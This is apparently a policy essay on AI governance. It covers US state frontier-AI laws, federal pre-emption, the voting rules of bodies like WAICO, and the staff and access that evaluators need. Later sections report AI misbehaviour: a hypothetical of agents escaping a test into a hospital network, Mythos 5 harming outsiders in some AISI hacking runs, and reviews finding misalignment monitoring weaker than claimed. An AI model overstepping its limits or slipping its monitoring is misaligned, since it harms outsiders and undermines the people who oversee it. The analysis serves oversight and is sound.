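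California relies on existing bodies to administer its frontier AI law, SB 53. Its Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, receives the incident reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the state may pass the reports to the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

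New York created a specialised office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026)). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January, when the law takes effect (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). They will have 72 hours to report an incident. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

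The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, while SB 53 has no such clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the clause could help New York defend its law against a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may burden interstate trade. The doctrine leaves states some room. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs.

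New York's final text also leaves out distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. A company could therefore build a very large model elsewhere and sell only a distilled version in New York. It would not have to report on either model to New York unless the distilled one crossed the computing threshold itself. Covering any model distilled from a frontier model, as the original RAISE Act did, would close this gap.

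### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Congress can displace state laws on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. AI companies generally prefer one federal rule to 50 state ones, while the states' defenders object to losing the only binding rules that exist. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not itself pre-empt any state law, so federal agencies or courts would have to act first. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal move since then, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That slightly overstates the limits on agencies, which can sometimes override state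 law if Congress has authorized them to.

Congress came closer to acting in June 2026, when a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan proposed pre-empting state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). By early December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026)). For now, companies have to follow California's law and prepare for New York's, and an Illinois law starts in 2027.

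A state drafter can prepare for a federal law. New York's office, for example, may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A company can then follow the federal rule instead, as long as it sends the state a copy of each report. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule becomes weaker. This spares companies from following two sets of rules and keeps the state informed, but it would not save the state law if Congress pre-empted it outright.

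California's state law SB 53 pre-empts city and county rules on frontier developers from 2025 onwards, according to LegiPlex, a database of legislation.

### One model across several borders

Suppose a company based in San Francisco trains a model far above the 10^26 threshold in a rented data centre, in a country with no law on frontier models. In March 2027 it starts selling online access to customers in Europe and the United States. In September it releases the weights of a newer version for anyone to download. In November criminals use a copy to break into a hospital's computers in Brazil.

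| Authority and hook | Before release | After release | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (chips) | Can attach conditions if the chips need an export licence | Has little hold on the model | Has little hold on the model |
| Host country (training, data centre) | Could inspect the data centre, but has no law to apply | Can stop further training there | Can stop further training there |
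| California (seat) | Receives summaries of the company's risk assessments | Can sue over missing or false reports | Receives a report if the incident is grave enough |
| New York (sale or use) | Can act only if the company develops or runs the model there | Can sue over missing or false reports | Receives a report if the incident is grave enough |
| EU AI Office (sale or use) | Receives a notification | Can demand documents, test the model and restrict sales | Can require changes to versions still on sale |
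| Brazil (harm) | Has no hold | Has no hold unless the company sells there | Can prosecute the criminals and hear a claim for damages |

Before March, California has the most information but no power to stop the release. The EU should also learn of the model early, because a company that intends to sell in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed 10^25 operations. But the Commission has little power over the company until the model reaches the European market. The host country is best placed to observe the training, but it has the least power to intervene.

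Once sales begin, the AI Office has the strongest powers of anyone in the table. It could restrict the model in Europe, but customers elsewhere would notice no difference unless the company changed the model for everyone.

The September release weakens every basis for jurisdiction except harm. Publishing weights counts as placing a model on the EU market, and New York's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, so the company must give both authorities documents. The company might exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did, but others would soon share copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that builds a model with such a licence into a product for the European market can become responsible for the model itself. The AI Office would then supervise a firm that may have neither the money nor the knowledge to make the model safe.

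After the attack, Brazil's prosecutors can charge the criminals if they find them. The hospital can sue the company in Brazil, but it would need an American court to enforce the judgment. Regulators in California and New York might not be told of the attack. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, harm from a cyberattack counts as a critical safety incident only if it comes from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If the criminals directed the attack themselves, the harm would fall outside that definition, however severe it was.

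Trager and colleagues' scheme would have affected the case much earlier. Its import rule depends on where a company trained its model, so members would have refused to import this one in March even if the United States had a certificate. The company would have known this when it chose the data centre. It could have trained the model in a certified country, or persuaded the host government to pass a law and apply for a certificate.

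## Choosing members and voting rules

A certification scheme like Trager and colleagues' would need several large markets among its members, so its founders would have to decide whom to invite before they could threaten anyone with a trade ban. They would also need a voting rule that sets how many members it takes to pass or block a decision. Every international AI body faces both choices, and they affect each other, because a voting rule that works for five governments can prevent a group of fifty from making decisions.

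### Four kinds of membership

A universal body, such as the UN with its 193 members, admits any state that wants to join. Almost every government has a seat, so few can complain that others made the rules without them. But the members disagree on most issues, and their agreements tend to be vague.

A regional body admits the states of one area. Stix thought her hypothetical European AI Agency would hardly need an admission procedure, since only the 27 EU countries take part in EU regulation and membership would change only when a new country joined the Union. EU countries also share courts and laws, which makes strong powers easier to accept. But a regional body can still be slow. Stix cites Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, who compared the EU to a tanker and a single country to a speedboat.

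Like-minded states can join together around a shared commitment, wherever they are located. Stix's example is the International Alliance for a Human-Centric Approach to AI, through which the EU sought to work with countries such as Canada, Japan and Singapore. Such groups agree quickly because the governments most likely to object are not members. A coalition of more than 20 states that came together on AI in September 2026 included neither the United States nor China. Such a group can agree on common tests and pool its members' buying power, but it has no jurisdiction where most frontier companies are headquartered.

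The smallest possible membership is two governments. They can talk in confidence, and each knows whom to blame if a promise is broken, but nobody else has a say, however much the outcome affects them.

Stix warns about both excluding countries and pressuring them to join, and these concerns are in tension. Members may deploy AI systems that harm excluded countries, but if staying out becomes too great a disadvantage, governments may join an effort that doesn't suit them. Observer status helps a little with both problems because it lets a country follow the work and speak up without accepting the obligations. It is a weak remedy for exclusion, though, because observers usually cannot vote.

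She also asks who should approve new members, a question founders tend to overlook. In some coordinating bodies the members decide, and in others an independent secretariat does. Existing members have a reason to keep out anyone who would dilute their influence, so founders who want the body to grow should write admission criteria into its founding text.

### What political science predicts

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, tried to explain why international institutions differ so much. They assume that states design institutions to serve their own goals, and that the differences are therefore mostly deliberate. They compare institutions on five dimensions:

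- membership, or who belongs
- scope, the range of issues the institution covers
- centralisation, meaning how far a single body carries out tasks such as gathering information or settling disputes
- control, or how members make collective decisions
- flexibility, the ways in which rules can adapt to new circumstances

Control includes how officials are elected and where the money comes from, but "The Rational Design of International Institutions" focuses on voting because it is easy to observe. The paper covers whether all members have equal votes, whether a minority can veto a decision, and whether a decision needs a simple majority, a larger one or unanimity. It treats control separately from centralisation, because a secretariat can collect everyone's data without gaining any power over what the members decide.

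Four features of the problem are supposed to explain an institution's design. The first is enforcement, meaning how strongly each state is tempted to cheat. The second is distribution, which arises when several agreements would leave everyone better off but states prefer different ones. The third is the number of states and how unequal they are. The fourth is uncertainty about what other states are doing, what they want, or how the world works.

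The article derives a set of conjectures from these, six of which concern membership and control. The three on membership are that founders restrict entry when the temptation to cheat is strong, that they also restrict it when they are unsure what others want, and that they widen it when the main difficulty is dividing the gains. The three on control are that each member has less individual power as numbers rise, that unequal contributors have unequal power, and that states insist on more individual power when they are uncertain how the world will turn out.

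One reason behind the membership conjectures is that a state that cheats enjoys the benefits of membership while weakening the rules, so the others would rather not admit it. An entry condition also reveals a state's intentions. Almost any government will say it wants safe AI, but only one that means it is likely to pass a licensing law or admit inspectors before it joins. When states disagree over who gets what, a larger group helps because more members have more things to trade.

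#### Applying the conjectures to AI

Suppose that several governments want to limit how fast companies automate AI research. Each would be strongly tempted to cheat, because a country that secretly carried on might gain a lead and cheating is hard to detect. For this case, the conjectures suggest a small group with demanding entry conditions. If governments instead want to share computing power and training with countries that have little of either, few have any reason to cheat, but they will argue about who receives how much and who pays. The conjectures then suggest a large group.

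A founder might question one step in this argument. Keeping cheats out protects the members when the benefits stay inside the group, as access to a market does, but not when the danger crosses borders. If an excluded country trains a model that attacks computers everywhere, the members suffer as much as anyone. Koremenos and colleagues note that excluded states may evade or undermine the rules. So for the most dangerous models, the countries that are hardest to trust may also be the riskiest to leave out, and the institution has to rely on strict verification rather than selective entry to protect its members.

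The conjectures about control conflict when applied to AI. A large membership implies that no state should have a veto, but deep uncertainty about the technology makes every state want one. Governments usually resolve this by making decisions less binding. They let a majority adopt recommendations that each government can ignore, or rules that it can opt out of. Koremenos and colleagues class such escape clauses as adaptive flexibility, which they distinguish from clauses that reopen the whole arrangement, such as sunset clauses.

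The unequal-contributions conjecture fits the International Monetary Fund well. Its largest contributors have the most votes, and the United States alone holds enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85% of the vote. By this reasoning, an AI body that depended on one or two countries for chips, models and money would give them extra votes too.

A theory predicts these tendencies, and companion studies in the same journal issue examined them in particular institutions, such as airline regulation, but this is weak support for a forecast about AI. Institutions also stop reflecting the balance of power they were built on. Germany and Japan still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45, even though they have since become much richer. If a founder gives today's AI leaders special votes, those leaders will probably keep them after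 they stop leading.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, its future headquarters, with the UN Secretary-General present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November the organization had 38 founding members.

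SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, lists WAICO's first 37 countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any EU country. SESEC also repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and people. The countries' combined totals are closer to 40% of each, and China has over two-fifths of the group's people.

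#### What the treaty sets up

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. The agreement gives the organisation four purposes: to make AI available to all, to expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to deal collectively with its risks. Its functions are more practical, and include matching members that need AI services with members that supply them, helping countries build skills, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. These purposes and functions cover only civilian AI.

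This body would be a coordinator with a benefit-sharing programme. Magliveras describes no power for it to test a model, inspect a company or punish a member. He says it might one day adopt legally binding principles, which the UN would then have to take into account. That seems a long way off for a body whose functions are to align, encourage and share.

The institution has two organs, a Council of all members that makes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson each year "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement leaves the chair's powers to rules the Council has yet to write. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. It can also grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, according to SESEC.

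Any state may apply to join, and the treaty sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. Open membership suits a body that mainly distributes benefits, as the conjectures would predict, but it would work badly for an inspectorate because joining reveals nothing about a government's intentions.

#### How many votes a decision takes

The Council must first try to reach consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that no member formally objects. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. At least two-thirds of all members must attend to form a quorum.

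With all 29 original signatories as members, as few as 14 votes could carry a decision, not 13 as Magliveras calculates. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.33, so 20 members have to attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, so 13 votes, or 65% of those cast, would fall short. The table gives the results for three sizes of membership, assuming equal votes and no abstentions.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass at the quorum | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
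|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Under the usual UN practice, a member that abstains does not count as voting. If one of the 20 members at a minimum session abstained, two-thirds of the remaining 19 would be 12.67, so 13 votes would be enough instead of 14. More abstentions would lower the number further, so the Council's rules of procedure should define "present and voting" precisely.

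Even without abstentions, 18 of the 38 members, less than half, could commit the rest. Attendance may be low because some small states can't send a minister to Shanghai every year. A drafter could prevent a minority from binding the other members by requiring the votes of two-thirds of all members, present or not, for the most important decisions, such as the budget and the admission of new members.

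China has no veto under this rule. If the 13 African members voted together at a full session of 38, they could block any proposal, including one from China. This is surprisingly egalitarian given how far ahead of the other members China is in AI, and it goes against the conjecture that unequal contributors get unequal control.

China may have accepted equal votes because it judged that they would attract members and carried little risk, as the organisation has little power to impose obligations. Another possibility is that China expects to lead by other means, since it hosts the headquarters, supplies most of the technology and will be present at every meeting. The consensus rule makes such informal influence more important, because a single member can hold up a decision until someone, presumably the chair, declares that efforts to reach agreement have failed. SESEC leaves open whether the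 organisation will be plural or will in practice spread Chinese standards. Equal votes alone won't settle that. Better evidence of plurality would be members adopting a standard that Chinese companies did not already use.

#### Starting with three members

The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. In November 2026 China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve it, through the Standing Committee of its legislature, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). No other member appears to have approved it by early December, when China was still preparing the organisation for full operation.

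Magliveras worries about what would happen if only three states ratified at first. Two of them would make a quorum, and he concludes that a single vote in favour could then carry a decision. That would be true only if the other state abstained, because one vote out of two is not a majority. His broader concern is still right, since two governments could run a world organisation between them.

A new Council has to adopt rules of procedure, financial regulations and a scale of contributions, and choose a chair. States that ratified later would need two-thirds of the votes to change these decisions if the other members objected. A low ratification threshold therefore enlarges the advantage that Stix expects a coordinating body's first members to have.

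Founders have used other thresholds. The IAEA's statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the agency could not begin with only small states or a single large one. A high threshold can delay an organisation's start, and one set too high may prevent it altogether. A compromise is to let the organisation start with a few members but treat its early rules as provisional until, say, half of the signatories have ratified and can vote on them again.

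#### Contributions and withdrawal

Members pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose this model.

In a class system, each member's contribution is set as a number of units. If, for example, one member paid 50 units, five paid 10 each and the other 32 paid one each, the total would be 132 units. The first member would cover 38% of the budget but have only one of the 38 votes. This arrangement suits the smaller members as long as the largest keeps paying. If it threatened to leave, they would have to either give in or find more than a third of the budget elsewhere.

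The organisation may also take money from other sources, including companies, individuals and international organisations, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort the organisation's purposes. These conditions are sensible, but the second is hard to apply to a company that offers members cheap AI services through the platform the organisation was set up to run. Companies can give money, but SESEC describes observer status as open only to states and intergovernmental organisations. It would have been better to let companies attend and speak, and to limit what they may give.

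A member can withdraw by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes. Leaving is easy enough to reassure a cautious government, but this also means that the organisation cannot rely on any member to stay. Magliveras thinks its future would be in doubt if the number of ratifications stayed low and members began to leave.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created the UN's two AI bodies, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua reported at the time that the Panel was due to present its reports to the Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

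Every UN member state may take part in the Dialogue, along with companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The panel's members serve as individuals and do not represent governments. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, the General Assembly appoints them for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. These rules give the panel a wide geographical spread without requiring states to negotiate its findings.

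The Dialogue and the panel have little need for voting rules because neither can bind anyone. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments cannot veto this summary and do not have to act on it. The resolution says that the panel's reports should be relevant to policy but should not prescribe it.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have left the panel without members. Majority voting let the panel start work, but it could not make the United States cooperate, and most of the companies whose data the panel needs are American. A majority can create a body that provides evidence despite the objections of a leading AI power, but it would gain much less by creating an inspectorate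 this way.

### A convention for states that share values

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, chose to govern AI through a treaty, without creating a new organisation. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, 2024). Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped negotiate the treaty.

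The convention applies to public authorities, but each country may choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or take other measures. The negotiators accepted this partly to keep the United States involved. The Biden administration signed the convention, but ratification is unlikely because its successor dislikes international rules. The drafters may therefore have weakened the text without securing US membership.

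The convention is also harder to join than the World AI Cooperation Organization. A state that did not take part in the negotiations can accede only by invitation, and every existing party has to consent. The conjectures predict such a restrictive entry rule when founders are unsure of others' intentions. Requiring unanimity protects the group from members who would ignore the treaty, but it also lets one party keep out a neighbour over an unrelated quarrel.

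The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Writing in the summer of 2026, Magliveras counted none and found that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed. The share of signatories understates support, because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries. Still, nearly two years without a ratification is slow for a group that chose its partners for their shared values.

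A country can belong to more than one of these groups. Georgia signed the European convention the day it opened for signature and later joined the Shanghai organisation. A government that joins both can get training and technology from the Shanghai organisation and make a human-rights commitment through the European convention. The two texts do not obviously conflict, but detailed standards might if both groups began to write them.

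### The United States and China

Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so an understanding between the two could do more to keep an accident from becoming a crisis than a treaty among a hundred other countries. Their officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was valuable, but it created no office and no duty to report, and neither side can check the other's compliance.

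An arrangement on AI incidents has to be more specific. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and enter the network of a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and have to judge whether it is an attack. For a call from Washington to help, the two sides need to have agreed beforehand which events require a call, which office calls which, how soon, and what the caller has to reveal. Each side also needs some assurance that the other won't use the information to exploit the weakness it describes.

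The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the American and Soviet navies is a good precedent. It set rules for ships and aircraft that met at close quarters, required each side to report collisions through naval attachés, and provided for a yearly review. Officers who knew the work ran it, and it survived several periods of very bad relations.

Later experience with China is less encouraging. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001, American officials had trouble getting anyone in Beijing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline is least reliable in a crisis if one side treats it as a favour it can withdraw. Contact between technical staff who exchange minor reports all year would probably be more reliable than a telephone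 reserved for emergencies.

A two-party channel needs no voting rule, since nothing happens unless both parties agree. Its weakness is that it excludes every other country. The hospital in the example could as easily be in Brazil or Kenya, whose governments would not be part of the channel. The two powers could reduce this problem by agreeing to pass warnings on to the countries concerned.

### Two views of who should have a seat

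The United States under President Trump objects to global governance of AI, not just to particular voting rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He favoured the independence and sovereignty of nations over bureaucratic management. When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel, the American representative called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. She said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate and that her country would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

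Developing countries have the opposite complaint, that others already make the rules without them. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, when the General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue. Its representative said AI could transform public services, education and health, but the benefits depended on a fair and inclusive international framework that secured access and kept the gap from widening. According to Xinhua, the representative said developing countries therefore had to take a full part in shaping that framework, under the principles of sovereignty, fairness and transparency.

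Participation in international AI initiatives is uneven. In 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

Both sides appeal to sovereignty. American officials fear that a majority of states, some of them hostile, could restrain American companies, while developing countries fear that a few companies and governments will decide which AI they get and on what terms. The American objection is a serious one against a body that could issue binding orders by majority vote, but it hardly applies to a panel whose reports are not binding. The case for wide participation is strongest where the whole world feels the consequences, as with access to technology or warnings of an attack. It is weaker for work that depends on company secrets,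 because 193 governments could not keep them.

A founder who needs both groups could give every member a vote on the general direction and leave operational decisions to a smaller board. At the IAEA, for example, all members meet in a General Conference, but a 35-member board makes most decisions. The outgoing board designates 13 of the members, chiefly from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. This gives the leading powers seats but no permanent veto, and the other countries hold a majority.

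An AI body would need to be careful in copying the IAEA's rule that gives board seats to the "most advanced" members. The IAEA's board designates these members every year, so a country can in principle lose its seat, but the list has changed little because nuclear industries take decades to build. The leading AI countries could change much faster. An AI body would do better to base these seats on something it can measure, such as the computing power within a member's borders, and to publish the figures before each round of designations.

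## Building technical capacity and hiring staff

An AI body that allots board seats by computing power needs staff who can check the figures governments submit. Stix recommends in-house testing for the same reason. She does not expect a public body to match AI companies' technical ability, and thinks full parity may not even be desirable. She wants enough in-house ability to judge whether a proposed rule is technically possible, track what models can do, and make rules sooner after the technology changes.

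The equipment on her 2021 list would be enough for a regulator that can buy or download the systems it studies. But frontier companies keep their newest models on their own servers and often use them internally before anyone outside can. A tester now also needs access to unreleased models and internal records, a secure place to work, and a way for company staff to talk to the tester without risking their jobs.

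### Models before release

"Pre-release access" can mean very different things. METR, the non-profit evaluation group that received Anthropic's incident records, assessed two of the company's models before their release in 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

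When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 in September, it had ten business days with the model and could read the reasoning the model writes before answering. METR still relied mainly on material from Anthropic, with its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic's material consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR received no payment for the work, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

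When a model completes most of the tasks in a test, the tester learns only that the model is at least that capable. An institution therefore has to keep writing harder tasks. Until it has them, it depends on the AI company's evidence, as Stix warned it might. Founders tend to budget for running tests, but they should also budget for developing new ones.

An access agreement should also specify which version of the model testers get, whether they can read its reasoning, how many requests they may send, and how many weeks they have. The version matters because if the company leaves on the filters that block dangerous requests, testers mostly learn how well the filters work.

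### Internal records

A company's records show how its model behaved in ordinary work and training, not just in tests, but they are hard to review because there are so many. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts (logs of what its models wrote and did). An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute for 1,750 hours a year would have needed almost 90 years to read the 9.2 million.

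A legal right to such records is of little use to an office that cannot search them. Anthropic used its own model to look for its own models' misconduct, which raises the question of whether such a tool can be relied on. An outside institution could use a competitor's model or one that it runs itself. It could also plant a few known incidents among the records to see whether the search finds them. This would have been a useful check on Anthropic's first search, which was incomplete.

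### Computing power and secure premises

The computing power an institution needs depends on what it tests. When testers reach a model through the company's servers, the company's chips do most of the computing. But the institution has to run models with published weights itself. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. One copy can serve many tests at once, so a few dozen chips would cover a lot of testing. Retraining a model to see whether it has hidden abilities takes several times as much memory, so a small institution would probably have to borrow time on a national supercomputer for that.

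The premises must be secure against attackers and able to contain AI agents. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, arguably more so than any one of the companies. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both cases as near misses and spent more on security.

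AISI's hacking tests show that an institution's own testing can put outsiders at risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 affected outsiders in nine of its 43 runs while running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Testers often need such a version, so an institution may hold a more dangerous model than any customer can buy. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in these tests. This makes the tests less realistic, since a real attacker would go online, but an institution can recover some realism by copying the websites and software its tasks require onto a closed network.

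### Voluntary and compelled access

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both test unreleased models because companies let them. Neither can compel a company to hand one over.

AISI and CAISI started with very different resources. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI, while in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. These sums are only a rough guide to what the institutes can spend today. By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's national AI computers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 advanced chips.

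CAISI has more agreements with AI companies than one would expect from its founding budget. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies that let CAISI evaluate advanced models as of mid-2026. The June executive order provides for up to 30 days of voluntary access for classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have been doing classified work for longer, assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024.

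Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington. CAISI has the government's largest group of people who can evaluate frontier models, but it can only make recommendations, while the security agencies have authority but less experience testing models. CAISI also lacks full control over its findings, since officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the new order into effect.

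Voluntary access can nevertheless go deeper than most laws would require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools. Legislators could require all of this, but they could hardly require engineers to be helpful when an evaluator asks what a log file means.

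The weakness is that the company decides how much access to give. Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements because nobody was forcing the company to make them, but says they fall short of the pledge. If he is right, no regulator can make OpenAI provide the rest of what it pledged.

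A voluntary scheme also covers only the companies that join. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, but the pilot behind it could assess agents only at the four companies that took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Compelled access gives the institution the same minimum from every company, including those that disliked its last report. But companies tend to answer the questions asked correctly and add little else, because lawyers handle the replies. Companies that now volunteer more may also cut back to what the law requires. I still expect most founders of such institutions to do better by setting a legal minimum that covers access to the model for a fixed time, incident records and the right to question staff, and negotiating for anything beyond it.

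Neither kind of agreement prevents another government from cutting off an institution's access to a model. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Asia Society. A testing institute in London or Nairobi could lose access the same way, even if the company wanted the testing to continue.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

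METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments show how much a reader's conclusions can depend on access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts removed, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Two of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards are likely to limit the harm from known kinds of misalignment. Claude, the model family under assessment, also reviewed the argument.

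METR's review of this part appeared on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

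Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or alignment training. That reason for reassurance will no longer hold as models improve. They also considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

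The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An analyst with only the public report could have reached the same verdict of low risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

On 5 November METR published two further pieces based on much wider access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks were low for the models of 15 July. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

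| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September test of Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days with the model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| October review | The internal risk report | Could veto or cut, but did neither |
| November assessment | The internal report and extensive other non-public data | Cut most of the evidence METR found most informative |

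*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions, which differed here too. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered that more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

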